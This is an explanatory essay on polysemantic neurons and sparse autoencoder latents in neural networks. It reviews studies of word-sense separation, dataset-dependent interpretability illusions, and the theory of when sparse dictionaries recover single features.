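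Comparing scores with chance is a good idea, and more researchers should do it. However, this index can't do what its name promises, for several reasons:

- **It never considers a single group.** The search starts at two, so a neuron with one meaning still gets divided. The finding that most high-scoring neurons have two or three groups is therefore weaker than it sounds.
- **The chance level for the first score doesn't work as described.** Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors together, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so should leave the silhouettes unchanged too. Yet they report that this score separates real neurons from randomised ones perfectly in the last stage.
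- **The third score doesn't compare the groups with each other.** Two groups that both clearly match "dog" would score well on it.
- **A general neuron can score highly.** If a dog neuron's patches sort neatly by breed, and the photographs have breed labels, the second score will be high as well.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. Ranking the neurons with 40 patches each instead of 50 gave a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for the third score. The headline result is unclear too. The paper scores how well the index distinguishes real neurons from randomised ones in the last stage, with 0.5 meaning chance, but its table gives 0.987 and its text gives 0.599.

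### A different dataset, a different meaning

Researchers can only group the inputs they have, which can mislead them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, by looking at the sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset at a time. Within a dataset, the top sentences often suggested a single simple concept, but in another dataset the same neuron could appear to stand for something else.

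The same illusion arose for directions in activation space that combine several neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

The "neurons" in this case were coordinates of vectors that were not the direct output of a function like ReLU, so features had little reason to line up with them. Gurnee and colleagues say we should expect polysemanticity there. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary neurons, but the warning about datasets applies to them too.

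Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and the beginning of "International Covenant". They first ran it on 300 million tokens. In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would have concluded that the neuron has a single, very narrow meaning and missed nearly everything it does.

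More data can also show that a neuron's meaning is broader than its label. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers very well, scoring above 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But far more words are outside titles than in them, so a test that samples both evenly understates how often the neuron activates on other text. When Gurnee and colleagues counted all its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles. The others were on section titles, so "title" would be a better label than "paper title".

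It is hard to establish that a neuron has only one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates almost only on French text, but they couldn't rule out that it also responds to some very rare kind of input. A random sample would probably miss such inputs, and an average would hide them.

Looking only at the strongest activations adds to the problem. Kopf and colleagues repeated their procedure on different parts of the activation range. Descriptions based on the top quarter did as well as those based on the top 1%. In the lower three quarters, the best of five scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not much above the 0.65 for descriptions borrowed from other neurons. Groups found among the strongest activations may therefore tell us little about the rest. (Some researchers read a neuron by its range of activation instead, because of a finding, which Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025),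 in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, summarise, that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges.)

### Grouping inputs by what drives the neuron

PRISM and the index both use a second model to determine which inputs are similar. That model may split or merge inputs differently from the network being studied. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by grouping inputs according to which neurons in the previous layer made the neuron fire.

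Each earlier neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a weight to a later neuron's input. If neuron 4e:55 fires on a cat because of whisker and ear detectors, and on a car because of wheel and window detectors, the two lists of contributions will differ greatly. DUNE scales these lists to the same overall magnitude before clustering them, so that only the relative sizes of the contributions matter. Its clustering algorithm determines the number of groups from the data and leaves doubtful cases unassigned.

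DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit for each group. A connection that matters mainly to one group goes to that group's subunit, and connections that don't clearly belong to one group are divided equally among the subunits. The subunits' inputs always add up to the original neuron's input, so the network behaves exactly as before. In DINOv2, an image model, the coherence of the images that most activated a unit rose from 36 for the original neurons to 65 for the subunits. The best of the sparse autoencoders that Bağcı and colleagues tested reached 57 and changed the network's output slightly.

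This seems to me the best grouping method because it relies on the network's own computation. But the exact match is not evidence that a neuron has several meanings, because any division of the incoming weights, even a random one, would add up to the original neuron.

DUNE assumes that if two different concepts activate a neuron, they do so through different earlier neurons. That is plausible, but inputs that arrive through different earlier neurons can still belong to the same concept. Grouping inputs by the contributions of earlier neurons would probably split the inputs to InceptionV1's dog-head neurons into two groups, because left-facing and right-facing heads reach them along separate pathways, even though these neurons detect dog heads regardless of direction. A general meaning often has to be assembled from separate parts, so separate pathways into a neuron are compatible with both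 ambiguity and generality.

### Intervening on the network

Intervention experiments can show that a group of inputs is more than a coincidence. Gupta and Kumar took ten neurons with a high index and, for each one, replaced the image patch that activated it most. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it, and putting a same-group patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.

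They take this to confirm that the groups are real. But a patch from the neuron's other group also lowered the activation. If the neuron had two meanings and either was enough to make it fire, a patch from the other group should have worked about as well. Perhaps the patches only work in suitable surroundings, which would point to context dependence, or perhaps one group activates the neuron less strongly than the other. It is hard to tell which from ten neurons with no breakdown by group.

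An ambiguous neuron and a general one should differ in what their activation does afterwards, but swapping patches only tests what makes a neuron fire. Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of their French neurons by setting them to zero. In the model with 70 million parameters, removing one neuron raised the average prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the error rose by only 0.2%. This is good evidence that the neurons help with French, but an average over other kinds of text could still hide a rare second use.

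Bağcı and colleagues tested their subunits in a model that writes captions for photographs. To remove a cake from a caption, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, found the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes", and made their values negative. At several rates of removal, this preserved more of the rest of the caption than doing the same to whole neurons or to the latents of sparse autoencoders. The subunits are therefore useful for editing. But later layers receive only the sum of a neuron's subunits, so the experiment doesn't show that those layers respond differently to the neuron's different triggers.

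A more direct test would be to raise the neuron's activation by the same amount in pictures of cats and in pictures of cars. If the neuron is ambiguous and later layers use the surrounding activity to resolve it, the change should favour "cat" in the cat pictures and "car" in the car pictures. If the neuron has one broad meaning, the change should have much the same effect in both. Surrounding activity can contain the information needed to tell the triggers apart. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases. Their combined activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else tested.

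Such a test would need care, because an artificial change can affect the output in ways that never occur in normal use. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing activity along a chosen direction can create an "interpretability illusion" of this kind. They reported cases in which changing one direction within a layer altered the model's answer, although replacing the whole layer's activity did not. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even good explanations can count as illusions by that definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. A sensible precaution is to keep the neuron's activation within the range it reaches on real pictures.

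## Do models and dictionaries separate the senses of an ambiguous word?

Nobody knows in advance how many meanings a neuron like 4e:55 has, so it is hard to check whether a method has divided them correctly. Ambiguous words are an easier case because lexicographers have already listed their senses. A researcher can collect sentences in which "bank" means a lender and others in which it means a riverside, and check whether a neuron or a latent responds differently to the two sets. Such words are also common. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, cite estimates that about 7% of English words have unrelated meanings and about 84% have related ones.

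### Word senses in a weighted sum

Researchers tried sparse dictionaries on word senses years before applying them to language model activations. Language software of the time often represented each word by one fixed vector, computed from the words that often occur near it. Words that occur near similar words, such as "shoe" and "jacket", therefore got similar vectors. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) examined how a single vector represents a word with several senses.

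Imagine going through all the text and replacing "tie" with "tie1" where it means clothing and "tie2" where it means a drawn match. Each new word would get its own vector, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Arora and colleagues proved that the vector of the original word is approximately an average of the two, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

$$v \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2$$

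If "tie" meant clothing in 90% of its occurrences in the text, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.1. The proof assumes a simplified model of text, in which the topic drifts slowly and words are more likely to appear if their vectors lie close to it. Under that model, the words around each occurrence of "tie" give an estimate of its vector, and averaging over all occurrences weights each sense by its frequency.

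To test this on real text, the researchers picked pairs of unrelated words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word. They compared the invented word's trained vector with the predicted average, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With a thousand pairs, the similarity averaged 0.91 for one standard type of word vector. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

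Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts, because infinitely many sums give the same result. Arora and colleagues got around this by analysing all words together. They looked for about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms, such that every word's vector was close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. This is sparse coding, and an SAE applies the same idea to activations. The words closest to the five atoms for "tie" included:

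- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, baritone

The method separated clothing from sport without being given a list of the senses of "tie". But its atoms seem to be topics in which a word occurs, and a single sense can occur in several topics. Two of the atoms for "tie" concern sport, where the word arguably has one sense. "Spring" has one atom for flowers, another for warm and humid weather, and a third for words like "months" and "year", all of which could belong to the season. The atom for "tie" that concerns opera singers is a mistake of a kind that Arora and colleagues say is common in the last atom or two. The method also can't count senses, because the limit of five atoms was the same for every word.

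The method did recognise a word's senses reasonably well. Arora and colleagues took 200 ambiguous words and their senses from WordNet, a database of English word senses. For each word, the method had to find the true senses among 20 candidates, each described by eight related words. When it chose four candidates, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers did about as well. The method needed the word's full vector as well as its atoms, because 2,000 atoms are far too few to cover every sense in English.

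A fixed word vector contains all of a word's senses. A language model computes a new activation for every occurrence of a word, so its activation on "bank" in a sentence about loans could in principle contain only the financial sense. The question for an SAE is therefore whether it activates different latents on different occurrences of the same word.

### Comparing the strongest latents

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, turned this question into a test called PS-Eval. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as when astronauts walk in outer "space" and someone has a "space" between his teeth. For each pair, the test checks which latent is most active on the shared word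 in each sentence. The top latent should be the same in both sentences exactly when the word's meaning is the same.

Minegishi and colleagues ran the test on SAEs that other researchers had published for three language models. The figures below restate their results as percentages:

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top latent when the meaning is the same | 94% | 72% | 74% |
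| Same top latent when the meanings differ | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| Pairs classified correctly | 66% | 51% | 52% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The SAE for GPT-2 small does better, but its top latent is still the same for most pairs with different meanings. For the other two models, the top latent is almost no help in telling whether the meaning has changed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAEs need separate tuning for each model.

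They also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. Larger dictionaries did better, but the improvement stopped at about 64 latents per dimension of the activation. They compared the usual ReLU with JumpReLU and TopK, two newer functions designed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents. ReLU did best and TopK worst, so they concluded that a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity doesn't guarantee better separation of meanings.

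That conclusion is plausible, but the ranking relies on a weak measure, the F1 score. It combines recall, the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and precision, the share of pairs with the same top latent that really have the same meaning. An SAE with a single latent that was always on top would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

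The published SAEs for Pythia and Gemma score 0.59 and 0.60, so this useless SAE would score higher than both. The ReLU version was also barely sparse, using an average of 531 latents to describe activations with 768 dimensions.

Another measure, specificity, is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. It rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards. It was also higher for the output of attention, which brings in information from other words, than for the other parts of a layer. This makes sense, because only the surrounding words can show which meaning of "space" is intended. But Minegishi and colleagues warn that an SAE whose latents activated at random would have almost perfect specificity. The SAE for attention output had a lower F1 score than the others, so some of its high specificity may come from its top latent changing even when the meaning stayed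 the same.

### What the top latent stands for

The test assumes that the most active latent represents the word's meaning. To check this, Minegishi and colleagues computed which tokens a latent's direction makes the model more likely to produce. For "space" meaning outer space, these tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" meaning a gap, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

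The results for "ball" are less encouraging. When the word meant a dance, the top tokens were "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues associate "park" with a social gathering, but a simpler explanation is that the latent represents the letters "ball" and promotes ways to continue them, as in "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". When the word meant the object, the top tokens included "handler" and "player", so the pair counts as a success even though the first latent may have had nothing to do with dancing.

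The test can also fail a good SAE. Suppose an SAE has one latent for the word "ball" in any sense and two weaker ones, one for dances and one for balls in sport. The two weaker latents would separate the meanings perfectly, but the latent for the word would always be the strongest, so the test would count a pair with different meanings as an error. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the meaning, and suggest comparing the whole pattern of latents.

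### Same word or same meaning?

A neuron that seems polysemantic may just respond to a word that has two meanings. To find out how much the word itself matters, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences in four conditions, shown here with "bank" as an illustration:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
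| Different word | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | "bank" (lender) and "carrot" |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word. For each noun or verb, it used two senses that are far apart in WordNet. It measured how similar neuron activations were on the two sentences of each pair, in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

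Averaged over layers, the order was the same in all nine models. Pairs with the same word and the same meaning were the most similar, then pairs with only the word in common, then pairs with only the meaning in common, and finally unrelated pairs. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise this with a lexical ratio, where $S$ is the average similarity in each condition:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word only}} - S_{\text{same meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

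The ratio is easy to misread as the share of similarity that comes from the word. Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity of two activations and sharing a meaning adds $m$. The formula then becomes

$$R = \frac{w - m}{w + m},$$

which is 0 when the two matter equally and 1 when only the word matters. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. This means that sharing a word matters about 6.5 times as much as sharing a meaning at the start, and about 1.8 times as much at the end.

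A high ratio at the start is unsurprising, because a language model begins by giving each token a fixed vector, which is the same for both senses of "bank". The ratio for these vectors is already between 0.71 and 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that it rises further in the first layer of the models that predict the next word, and conclude that the input doesn't fully explain the effect. In GPT-2, though, the ratio rises only from 0.713 to 0.735, then falls to 0.629 by the second layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, which can read the words on both sides, the first layer already lowers it. The vectors seem to represent the word at first and gradually come to represent its sense, without ever losing the word entirely.

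They also tried to remove the word's influence. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activation on the word's synonyms from the average on the word itself. They then deleted the 20 directions along which these differences varied most, less than 1% of the dimensions. The ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. These numbers are hard to interpret because, according to the paper, the deletion made same-word pairs slightly more similar and synonyms less similar, which should have widened the gap between them instead of narrowing it.

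### Neurons that are blind to sense

For each neuron, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between its average activations on the two senses by its typical variation within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. Fewer than 1% of neurons in the smaller models were selective for a typical word. Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for "form detectors", neurons that fire reliably on one word and much less on others. They chose these without using any information about sense, and about two thirds were sense-blind.

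Next, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The experiment covered 53 words in GPT-2:

| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
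| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The selective neurons mostly affect their own sense. Ait Hou and Hwa calculate that replacing them is 6.6 times as specific as replacing sense-blind ones, but most of that comes from sense B. For sense A, the effect of 0.55 is smaller than the change of 0.64 from replacing neurons at random, so it is weak evidence by itself. A separate measurement also supports the distinction between selective and sense-blind neurons. GPT-2 chose words that fit the right sense 73% of the time, and this fell by 8 percentage points without the selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones.

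The distinction between selective and blind neurons helped somewhat with editing. The researchers used ROME, a method that rewrites some of a model's weights, to change what the model predicted for one sense of a word while trying to leave the other sense alone. Restricting the edit to selective neurons raised its selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, while editing only the blind neurons gave 0.512. The improvement is statistically significant ($p = 0.002$) but small.

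Neurons that individually seem blind to a word's sense may still carry information about it together. In another test, a simple classifier tried to identify the sense of 20 ambiguous nouns from GPT-2's activations. It was right 89.8% of the time with the more selective neurons, 88.3% with all of them and 83.6% with the blind ones. The last figure may be partly because one sense is more common than the other. But in a different experiment, a group of randomly chosen neurons also scored above chance, at 68.9%, which suggests that information about sense is spread thinly over many neurons.

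### Does a larger dictionary help?

If SAEs recovered one meaning per latent, we might expect few latents to be sense-blind, meaning that they fire similarly for both senses of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa examined published SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. For each word, they counted the sense-blind latents among those that fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense.

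| Layer of GPT-2 | Sense-blind, 32,000 latents | Sense-blind, 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

Quadrupling the dictionary size didn't help in four of the five layers. SAEs for Pythia-410M gave similar results, between 19% and 36%. The true shares may be higher, because the data contain only about ten sentences per sense. With so few sentences, a latent with no preference would seem to prefer one sense by chance perhaps a quarter of the time.

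Ait Hou and Hwa say in their summary that these latents "blend" the senses of a word, but this doesn't follow. A latent that fires on "bank" in every sense could stand for the word "bank", which would make it general rather than ambiguous. Likewise, a latent in *MetaSAEs* (2026) that fires on both "too hot" and "me too" might stand for the word "too". A model needs to represent words as well as senses, if only to spell and rhyme, so even a perfect dictionary would contain some latents that fire on a word whatever its sense. This would also explain why a larger dictionary has just as many of them. Ait Hou and Hwa partly agree, since they write later in the paper that such latents are monosemantic for a word form but not for a concept.

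It would be a real failure if the model distinguished a word's senses but none of the SAE's latents for that word did. The percentages don't show whether this happens. To find out, one could train one classifier to identify the sense from all of the word's latents and another to identify it from the original activations, then compare their accuracy.

### A latent for 232 words

The paper's main example is latent 5132 in the smaller SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. It is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick", "dance" and "cell". Its automatic description is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs", but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, far too often for that description to fit. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form.

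This is the least convincing step in their argument. A latent that fires on "foot", "church" and "kick" doesn't indicate which of these words is present, so it is a poor detector of word form. It would surely fail their test for form detectors, which requires a neuron to respond much more to one word than to others. It is more likely to be a very broad latent that represents something common to about half of all text, or that adjusts the model's output in some general way, as the always-active neurons in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues do. Any unit that broad will respond similarly to the two senses of "church", for the same reason that it responds similarly to "church" and "kick". If it also fires on synonyms of these words and on words with a single sense, which one could test, then word form explains little of its activity.

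In the paper, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word. The researchers had chosen those inputs for their ambiguous words, which recur in different senses, and they say that 57% is not an overall error rate.

Ait Hou and Hwa's correction gives a more useful figure. It lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if the neuron is a form detector, and it reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average over all layers. They describe this as a conservative lower bound, since they corrected for only the 50 strongest form detectors per word. About nine in ten flagged neurons remained polysemantic after the correction. Shared words can't explain 4e:55, which responds to photographs, or the neuron that Bricken and colleagues found for Korean text and HTTP requests. The paper still gives good advice, which is to check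 whether the top examples for a unit in a language model all contain the same word before calling the unit polysemantic.

### How separate are the senses?

PS-Eval and the four conditions assume that two uses of a word either have the same sense or don't, but this is often debatable. PS-Eval counts an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth as the same meaning, so an SAE that used one latent for clearings and another for narrow gaps would lose a point. Trott and Bergen take another example from Tuggy, the verb "paint". Painting a portrait in oils and painting a landscape in watercolours seem to share a sense, but it is unclear whether painting stripes on a road does too. Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Shades of meaning* that teams of lexicographers have spent months dividing up the senses of words like "run", and the result is still subjective.

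People's ratings confirm that relatedness comes in degrees. For *RAW-C* (2021), Trott and Bergen asked people how related the two uses of a word were in 672 pairs of short sentences. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (the same meaning), the median was 4 for uses that dictionaries put under the same sense, 1 for uses under different senses, and 0 for homonyms such as "bat". Ratings for words with related senses varied widely. People saw a close relation between "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and a weaker one between "brain cell" and "prison cell".

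Language models show a similar gradation. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020) had people arrange the senses of 32 words on a screen, with related senses closer together. Their arrangements correlated with the distances between BERT's vectors for the same senses. Haber and Poesio (2024) reviewed this kind of evidence in *Polysemy* and concluded that related senses range from practically the same to as dissimilar as a homonym's unrelated meanings.

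Some psychologists think that separate senses are an invention of lexicographers. Trott and Bergen tested this view in two experiments with about 180 people each. Participants read two sentences in a row, such as "They liked the marinated lamb" and "They liked the friendly lamb", and decided whether each made sense. If only gradual differences in use matter, then the distance between BERT's vectors for the two uses of "lamb" should predict how hard the second sentence is, and knowing whether the dictionary lists the uses as separate senses should not improve the prediction.

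The boundary between senses affected people's responses even after Trott and Bergen took BERT's distances into account. In the first experiment, people answered correctly 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed, and they took about 90 milliseconds longer after a change. People were also slower when the two uses were further apart, even within a single sense. Trott and Bergen concluded that people have distinct senses and also a continuous space of meaning, in which uses of the same sense are drawn together and uses of different senses are pushed apart. They found no sign that homonyms need separate treatment once sense and distance are known.

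*Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) added a second continuous measure alongside BERT's distances, based on how strongly people associate each use of a word with the physical senses and with parts of the body. The dictionary boundary was still by far the best predictor of how related people found two uses. This makes it less likely that the boundary merely makes up for differences people see between uses but BERT's distances miss. A third measure could still do better, but the evidence currently favours real, if fuzzy, divisions between senses.

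"Bat" and "bank" each have two clearly separate meanings, and an SAE that can't distinguish them when the model does has lost something. "Paint" may have no exact number of senses to recover, so neither two latents nor five would be a clear mistake. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) argues that related senses call for a graded measure for this reason. To test SAEs this way, one could compare all the latents active on each use of a word in the RAW-C sentences. If the latents reflect meaning as people's judgments do, two uses should share fewer of them as their rated relatedness falls, with an extra drop where the sense changes.

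## When does a sparse dictionary recover single meanings?

Most of what a network represents, unlike the word "bank", has no list of senses to check an SAE against, so it helps to know when an SAE should succeed. Signal processing has a good deal of theory on this, because engineers there also try to recover many unknown numbers from fewer measurements.

Suppose a network stores $N$ features in a layer with fewer than $N$ dimensions. For an SAE to find them, each activation has to be a sum of the features' directions $w_i$, weighted by their strengths $x_i$:

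$$a = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_N w_N$$

The decoder can only add up directions, so it can't properly represent a feature that the network encodes in some other way. Recovering single meanings also requires that the directions be far enough apart to distinguish and that only a few features be active at once.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) gives the standard result on how sparse the features must be. If at most $K$ of the $N$ features are active, a layer is usually large enough for them to be recovered when its number of dimensions exceeds some constant times $K \log(N/K)$. With 1,000 features and 20 active, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 78, so 200 dimensions may well be enough. Nobody knows $N$ or $K$ for a real network.

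A 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad, which *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites, gives a stricter condition that covers the worst case. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of the directions. If a set of strengths that fits the activation has fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ active features, it is always the sparsest one that does. For three directions at 120° to one another, $\mu$ is 1/2 and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem guarantees recovery only when one feature is active at a time.

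Both results assume that the directions are known. An SAE has to learn them from examples, and this only works if the examples show the features in different combinations.

### A pair that never separates

Suppose every French text in the training data is a legal text, and every legal text is French. The network still stores "French" and "legal" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and both features always have the same strength $x$. Each of these texts then contributes

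$$x w_1 + x w_2 = x(w_1 + w_2).$$

The SAE receives only the sum, and countless other pairs of directions have the same sum. Merging the two latents into one also lowers the sparsity penalty. Each latent's penalty is its activation multiplied by the length of its direction, so separate latents for "French" and "legal" have a total penalty of $2x$. A single latent along $w_1 + w_2$ reconstructs the activation just as well, but its penalty is only about $1.41x$ because its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$.

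A French novel or a Spanish contract would help separate the two meanings, but more French contracts would not. In principle, it would also help if the strengths of the two meanings varied independently, because the activations would then fill the wedge between their two directions, and the edges of the wedge would show where those directions lie.

Whether the merged latent is a mistake depends on the later layers. If they respond only to the sum, "French legal text" is a single meaning by the standard of use, and there was nothing to separate. If some later neurons respond to $w_1$ and others to $w_2$, the latent hides a distinction that the network uses.

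### The encoding gap

Even an SAE with a perfect dictionary can misread an activation. Take the earlier example of three features on two neurons, with directions at 120° to one another. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (1/2, 0.87). The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount $t$ leaves the activation unchanged. The strengths that fit are therefore exactly those of the form

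$$(1 + t,\; 1 + t,\; t).$$

If strengths can't be negative, $t$ has to be at least 0. Any $t$ above 0 switches on the third feature and raises the total, so the sparsest answer is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. If negative strengths were allowed, $t = -1$ would give (0, 0, −1), which is sparser but wrong.

An SAE does not search for this answer. If its encoder weights are the feature directions, it returns (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the simple readout did earlier. Doubling the weights would correct this case, but the encoder would then return 2 instead of 1 when only feature 1 is active.

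No other weights work either. The first latent's activation can match feature 1 both with and without feature 2 present only if the latent's weights are perpendicular to feature 2's direction. For the same reason, they must be perpendicular to feature 3's direction. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with zero weights can't respond to feature 1.

O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this for layers with more features than dimensions and at least two features active at a time. They call the difference between the ideal answer and the encoder's answer the amortisation gap, because an SAE learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of searching for the best answer to each. A plainer name is the encoding gap.

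In the three-feature example, the encoder activates the right latents at the wrong strength, which doesn't give them a second meaning. In a layer with thousands of features, though, the same interference could activate a latent when its feature is absent. The latent would then look polysemantic even though its direction represented a single feature.

The gap also seems to affect what the SAE learns. O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs with sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths for each input, on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. Sparse coding recovered the strengths and directions roughly 10% better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that the gap is the largest source of error and persists with more training examples, so SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar features.

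O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a short description, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was about 0.6 for the SAE and 0.83 for a version whose encoder had an extra layer. But a method that searches for the strengths, and so should have the smallest gap, also scored about 0.6. They attribute this to poor training, which is possible. The experiment shows that a larger encoder can help, but not that it helps by closing the gap.

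### Too few active latents

Whoever trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of latents it uses per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong one learns the wrong latents. Researchers usually present the choice as a trade-off instead, in which fewer latents give a simpler description but a larger error.

In their smallest experiment, there were five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started from this solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each took on a little of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative instead, those four latents each took on a negative amount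 of it. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

A larger experiment, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, shows why this happens. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and a dictionary of the true features had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. When too few latents can be active to represent every feature present, an SAE reconstructs the input better if each latent also includes part of the features that usually occur with its main one.

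An L0 that was too high also led to mixing, but many latents were still correct, and it was easier to recover from than an L0 that was too low. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the true features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and was raised kept many wrong ones.

These features were all perpendicular, and there were fewer of them than dimensions, so the data contained no superposition and each feature could have had its own neuron. The SAE's settings alone caused the polysemantic latents.

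For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how similar the latents' directions are, since mixing makes them overlap. In the artificial data, average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also classified text best at around that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the problem may be widespread. But average similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 in one Gemma layer, and an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so the check is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the right one.

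### The price of purity

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* describes this conflict in general terms. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the squared error of the reconstruction. Polysemanticity measures how far the latents' directions are from the nearest true feature. A latent aligned with one feature scores 0, and a latent halfway between two perpendicular features scores 0.5. The paper proves that limiting polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion, and may raise them.

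With perpendicular features of equal strength and some other simplifications, the cost is easy to calculate. Each active latent in a monosemantic SAE accounts for one feature, and each missing feature adds 1 to the error, so

$$\text{rate} + \text{distortion} = \text{average number of features present}.$$

If five features are present on average and the SAE can use three latents, a monosemantic SAE has an error of at least 2. An SAE that merges features can have a lower error.

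Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three features: thunder, lightning and cheese. It could use them for thunder and cheese, and make an error whenever lightning occurs. Or it could merge thunder and lightning, replacing the thunder latent with one for both together. That removes the error when the two occur together, but adds one when thunder occurs alone. Merging therefore leads to fewer errors if thunder occurs with lightning more often than without it.

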